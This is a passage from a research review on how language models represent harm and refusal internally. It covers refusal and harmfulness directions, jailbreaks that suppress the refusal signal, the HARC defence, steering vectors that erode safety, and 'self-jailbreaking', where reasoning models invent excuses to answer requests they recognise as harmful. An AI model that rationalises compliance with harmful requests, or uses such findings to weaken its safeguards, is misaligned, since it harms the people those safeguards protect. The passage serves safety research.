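Removing one direction at an early layer can change how strongly another appears in later layers, even if the two are at right angles, because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when others are removed. They found several and conclude that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

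Their search also reduced the side effect on TruthfulQA. Removing the difference of averages lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. At least part of the first drop therefore came from using an imprecise direction, not from the loss of refusal.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these refusals concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks the model can't do and questions that treat it as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs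 were close to 0. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

However, these directions had nearly the same effect when used for steering. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and at least 93% for harmless ones, so the share of correct decisions stayed at about 50%. Steering made the model more likely to refuse but no better at telling which requests to refuse, much as adding a constant to the "yes" logit only moves a threshold.

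Any two effective directions will look alike when rates are near 100%, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen 7B, which left both rates at about half.

The choice of direction mattered more for the content of the refusal. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

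To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with ten refusal features together reproduced the trade-off, while random features had a much weaker effect. Similarly, removing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests.

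So the single direction reported in 2024 is a poor description of how models represent refusal, though it describes well how steering can change it. Both revisions still focus on refusal and do not establish whether a model recognises harm separately.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that language models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the special tokens that end the user's turn. To separate harm from refusal, they looked at the model's mistakes, where it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

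The model's representations of harmful requests it had accepted were closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model had refused were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. The first position therefore reflects whether the request is harmful, and the second reflects whether the model is about to refuse it.

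From the first position, Zhao and colleagues computed a *harmfulness direction*, the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the activations for harmless requests also makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't distinguish it from the refusal direction. They therefore built a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. For example, they told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

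| Request | Steering | Answer to "Could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

The second row is strong evidence that the model represents harm separately from refusal, because a push towards refusal would produce the opposite of "Certainly". The third row is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues take it to mean that steering towards refusal leaves the model's judgement unchanged, but in the last row the same steering produces "No" even for a request about a bomb, so it may simply make that word more likely.

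A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the online summary of the study, raised the related objection that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes a signal to output refusal tokens. They consider it an open question whether models represent the idea of declining at all or just produce those tokens.

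Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal also barely changed. They used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. In Qwen2, it detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

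Other languages can cause the same kind of failure. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. In many cases where a model complied, a probe could still classify the request as harmful, but the hidden state was too weakly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the languages with the least training data, the representation of harm itself was often poor.

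### Which steps decoding can reach

These results suggest dividing a refusal into three steps.

| Step | Evidence that it is distinct | What a decoding-level change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Accepted harmful requests still group with harmful ones | Use the signal, but not improve it for a given text |
| Deciding to refuse | The model can recognise harm and still comply | Impose a decision, if something supplies the right one |
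| Wording the refusal | Different directions produce different kinds of refusal at similar rates | Change it directly |

Decoding has the most control over wording, because the choice of opening can make a refusal sound apologetic or helpful. Qi and colleagues showed that forcing a few opening tokens is also enough to override the model's decision about whether to refuse, and the decoding program can use a detector such as Latent Guard to determine when to force them. A decoding-level change may therefore be enough when the model recognises harm but complies anyway.

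Reweighting can do much less when the model doesn't recognize a harmful request. If the hidden states for a disguised request look like those for a harmless one, neither the logits nor a probe on those states will indicate that the model should refuse. A program can wait until the response reveals the harm, as Any-Depth Alignment does, or use another model. Otherwise, the model has to represent the request differently, which requires changing its hidden states or weights.

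The distinction between deciding to refuse and wording the refusal is less certain than the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. Joad and colleagues show that the wording can vary while the refusal rate stays the same, but no experiment discussed here found a decision to refuse that was independent of the tokens expressing it.

### Training the two signals together

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between recognising harm and refusing, training might close it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, first measured the gap in Llama 3.1 8B. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged most in the late layers. The researchers then compared three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27:

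| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Automatic rewording of the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

In the second row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was present, which is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines the outcome.

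The harmfulness signal returned once the model began to write. For the persona and reworded requests, it became about as strong as for an ordinary harmful response. For code, it was weaker but still distinguishable from the signal for harmless text. Chua and colleagues describe this as the model recognising harmful content while generating it. As with Any-Depth Alignment, the harm is already visible in the text by then, but training can use the signal.

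HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains a small set of added weights. Let *p*ₕ be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and *p*ᵣ the similarity between the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_h)+\max(0,\,m-p_r)$$

where *m* is the level that both signals should reach. With invented numbers, if *m* is 0.5 and a persona prompt gives *p*ₕ = 0.6 and *p*ᵣ = 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises either signal for being positive. A second pair of losses does the same for hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the response.

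The formula raises both signals on some requests and lowers both on others, so they tend to move together, but it doesn't make one depend on the other. After training, the two directions were much more similar in the layers concerned. Training also includes examples of refusals and a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses to harmless requests close to the original ones.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows attack success averaged over four kinds of jailbreak. The other columns show the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

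| Method | Llama, attack success | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| RepBend, which reshapes hidden states more broadly | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| CAST, which steers towards refusal when it detects harm | 35.5% | 28.3% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
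| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

HARC reduced successful attacks by more than three quarters in both models while also reducing refusals on XSTest. On a second test of over-refusal, the rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2% in Qwen. Average scores on knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the same examples left more attacks successful than HARC did and more than doubled refusals on XSTest. HARC's advantage over fine-tuning must come from the added losses, though these include the KL penalty as well as the coupling.

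Versions trained only on the prompt or only on the response reduced attack success about as much on average as the version trained on both, but the version trained on both had the lowest over-refusal.

Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to defend against. Their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC works by strengthening a signal that is already there, but these prompts barely activate either direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell much further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the other three kinds of attack succeeded less than 1% of the time.

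HARC also doesn't protect a model whose weights an attacker can change. Training on about 160 harmful examples undid it. Chua and colleagues suggest that a change confined to a few directions is easier to reverse than a broad one. They didn't test HARC against attackers who know about it and design prompts to get around it.

### Reasoning towards compliance

In models that reason before they answer, the failure to refuse a request they recognize as harmful can arise after they have read the prompt. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters whose developers had further trained them on mathematics, code or other reasoning problems. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards the rate was 60% to 95%, although the training material was harmless and the requests contained no jailbreak.

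The models' reasoning often included an excuse for answering that the user hadn't given. In response to a request for ways to steal customers' credit card details, one model's reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. In other cases, the reasoning treated a request as hypothetical, educational or for a story. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking* and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the rest must have other causes. One of the models was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers found none of the typical excuses in them.

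In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. Every request in this test was harmful, so a model that classified everything as unsafe would score 100%. The statements in the reasoning are better evidence that the models recognised the harm.

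Yong and Bach then measured how the excuses changed the hidden states of s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 7B. They used one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance score rose by 3.1 on average and the perceived-harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, the scores changed by only −0.2 and 0.1. The earlier reasoning was identical in both cases, so the excuse caused the shift.

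Regenerating a sentence is a decoding-level change, and here it kept the hidden states from moving towards compliance, though it relied on GPT-5 to identify the excuses. Yong and Bach also cite an earlier finding that reasoning models become much safer when forced to skip their reasoning. This is easy to do during decoding, but the model loses the ability that the training was meant to add.

Steering the model towards perceived harmfulness just after an excuse also restored refusals, and stronger steering restored them more often. Retraining with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to the original 1,000 gave a lasting remedy, raising the refusal rate above 95% without lowering scores on science and mathematics. The retrained model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but they no longer led it to comply. Its measured tendency to comply had fallen, which suggests that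 the examples mainly changed the decision about whether to comply.

### When steering for something else weakens refusal

Changing a model's hidden states can make it treat a request as harmful when it otherwise wouldn't, which reweighting next-token probabilities can't do directly. Changing hidden states can also damage properties that nobody meant to change. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models with two kinds of vector, both meant for ordinary purposes. One kind made the models more likely to comply with requests, and was built from harmless instructions paired with compliant and refusing replies. The other made them answer in JSON, and was built from questions asked both with and without a request for JSON.

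Both vectors did their intended job. In Gemma 7B, compliance steering lowered refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. Both also lowered refusals of harmful requests:

| Harmful requests refused | Unsteered | Steered to comply | Steered to JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% | 11% | 23% |
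| Gemma 7B | 85% | 53% | 70% |

The measured effect depends on the judge. With a second model classifying refusals, compliance steering lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 90% to 68%, while JSON steering lowered it only to 85%. Llama 3's refusal rate without steering was 86% under this judge, compared with 25% under the first, and compliance steering lowered it from 86% to 30%. Compliance steering therefore clearly weakens refusal, but much of the apparent damage from JSON steering may come from how the first judge classifies JSON responses. A separate test counted harmful answers instead of refusals, and JSON steering still raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from zero to 11.5%.

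A simple model shows how a harmless vector can do this. Suppose the model refuses when a score *w* · *h* is above zero, where *w* is the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering adds α*v* to the hidden state, so the score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)=w\cdot h+\alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

In a made-up example, a harmful request scores 1, α is 2 and *w* · *v* is −0.6. The score drops to −0.2, and the model complies. The score stays the same only if *w* and *v* are at right angles. This can't be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random directions weakened safety, and a random direction is almost at right angles to any given *w*.

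The steered and unsteered models' token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a response. A JSON answer starts with a bracket, so it can't open with "I'm sorry". A decoding rule that enforced JSON might have the same side effect, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test one.

Including refusals of harmful requests in the examples prevented most of the damage to Llama 3 8B's safety. Xiong and colleagues built a new compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with compliant replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. With this vector, the model gave harmful answers to 5% of plainly worded harmful requests, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. It refused only 1% of harmless requests. An automated attack that keeps rewording its requests succeeded 76% of the time with the new vector, compared with 93% with the original and 73% without steering.
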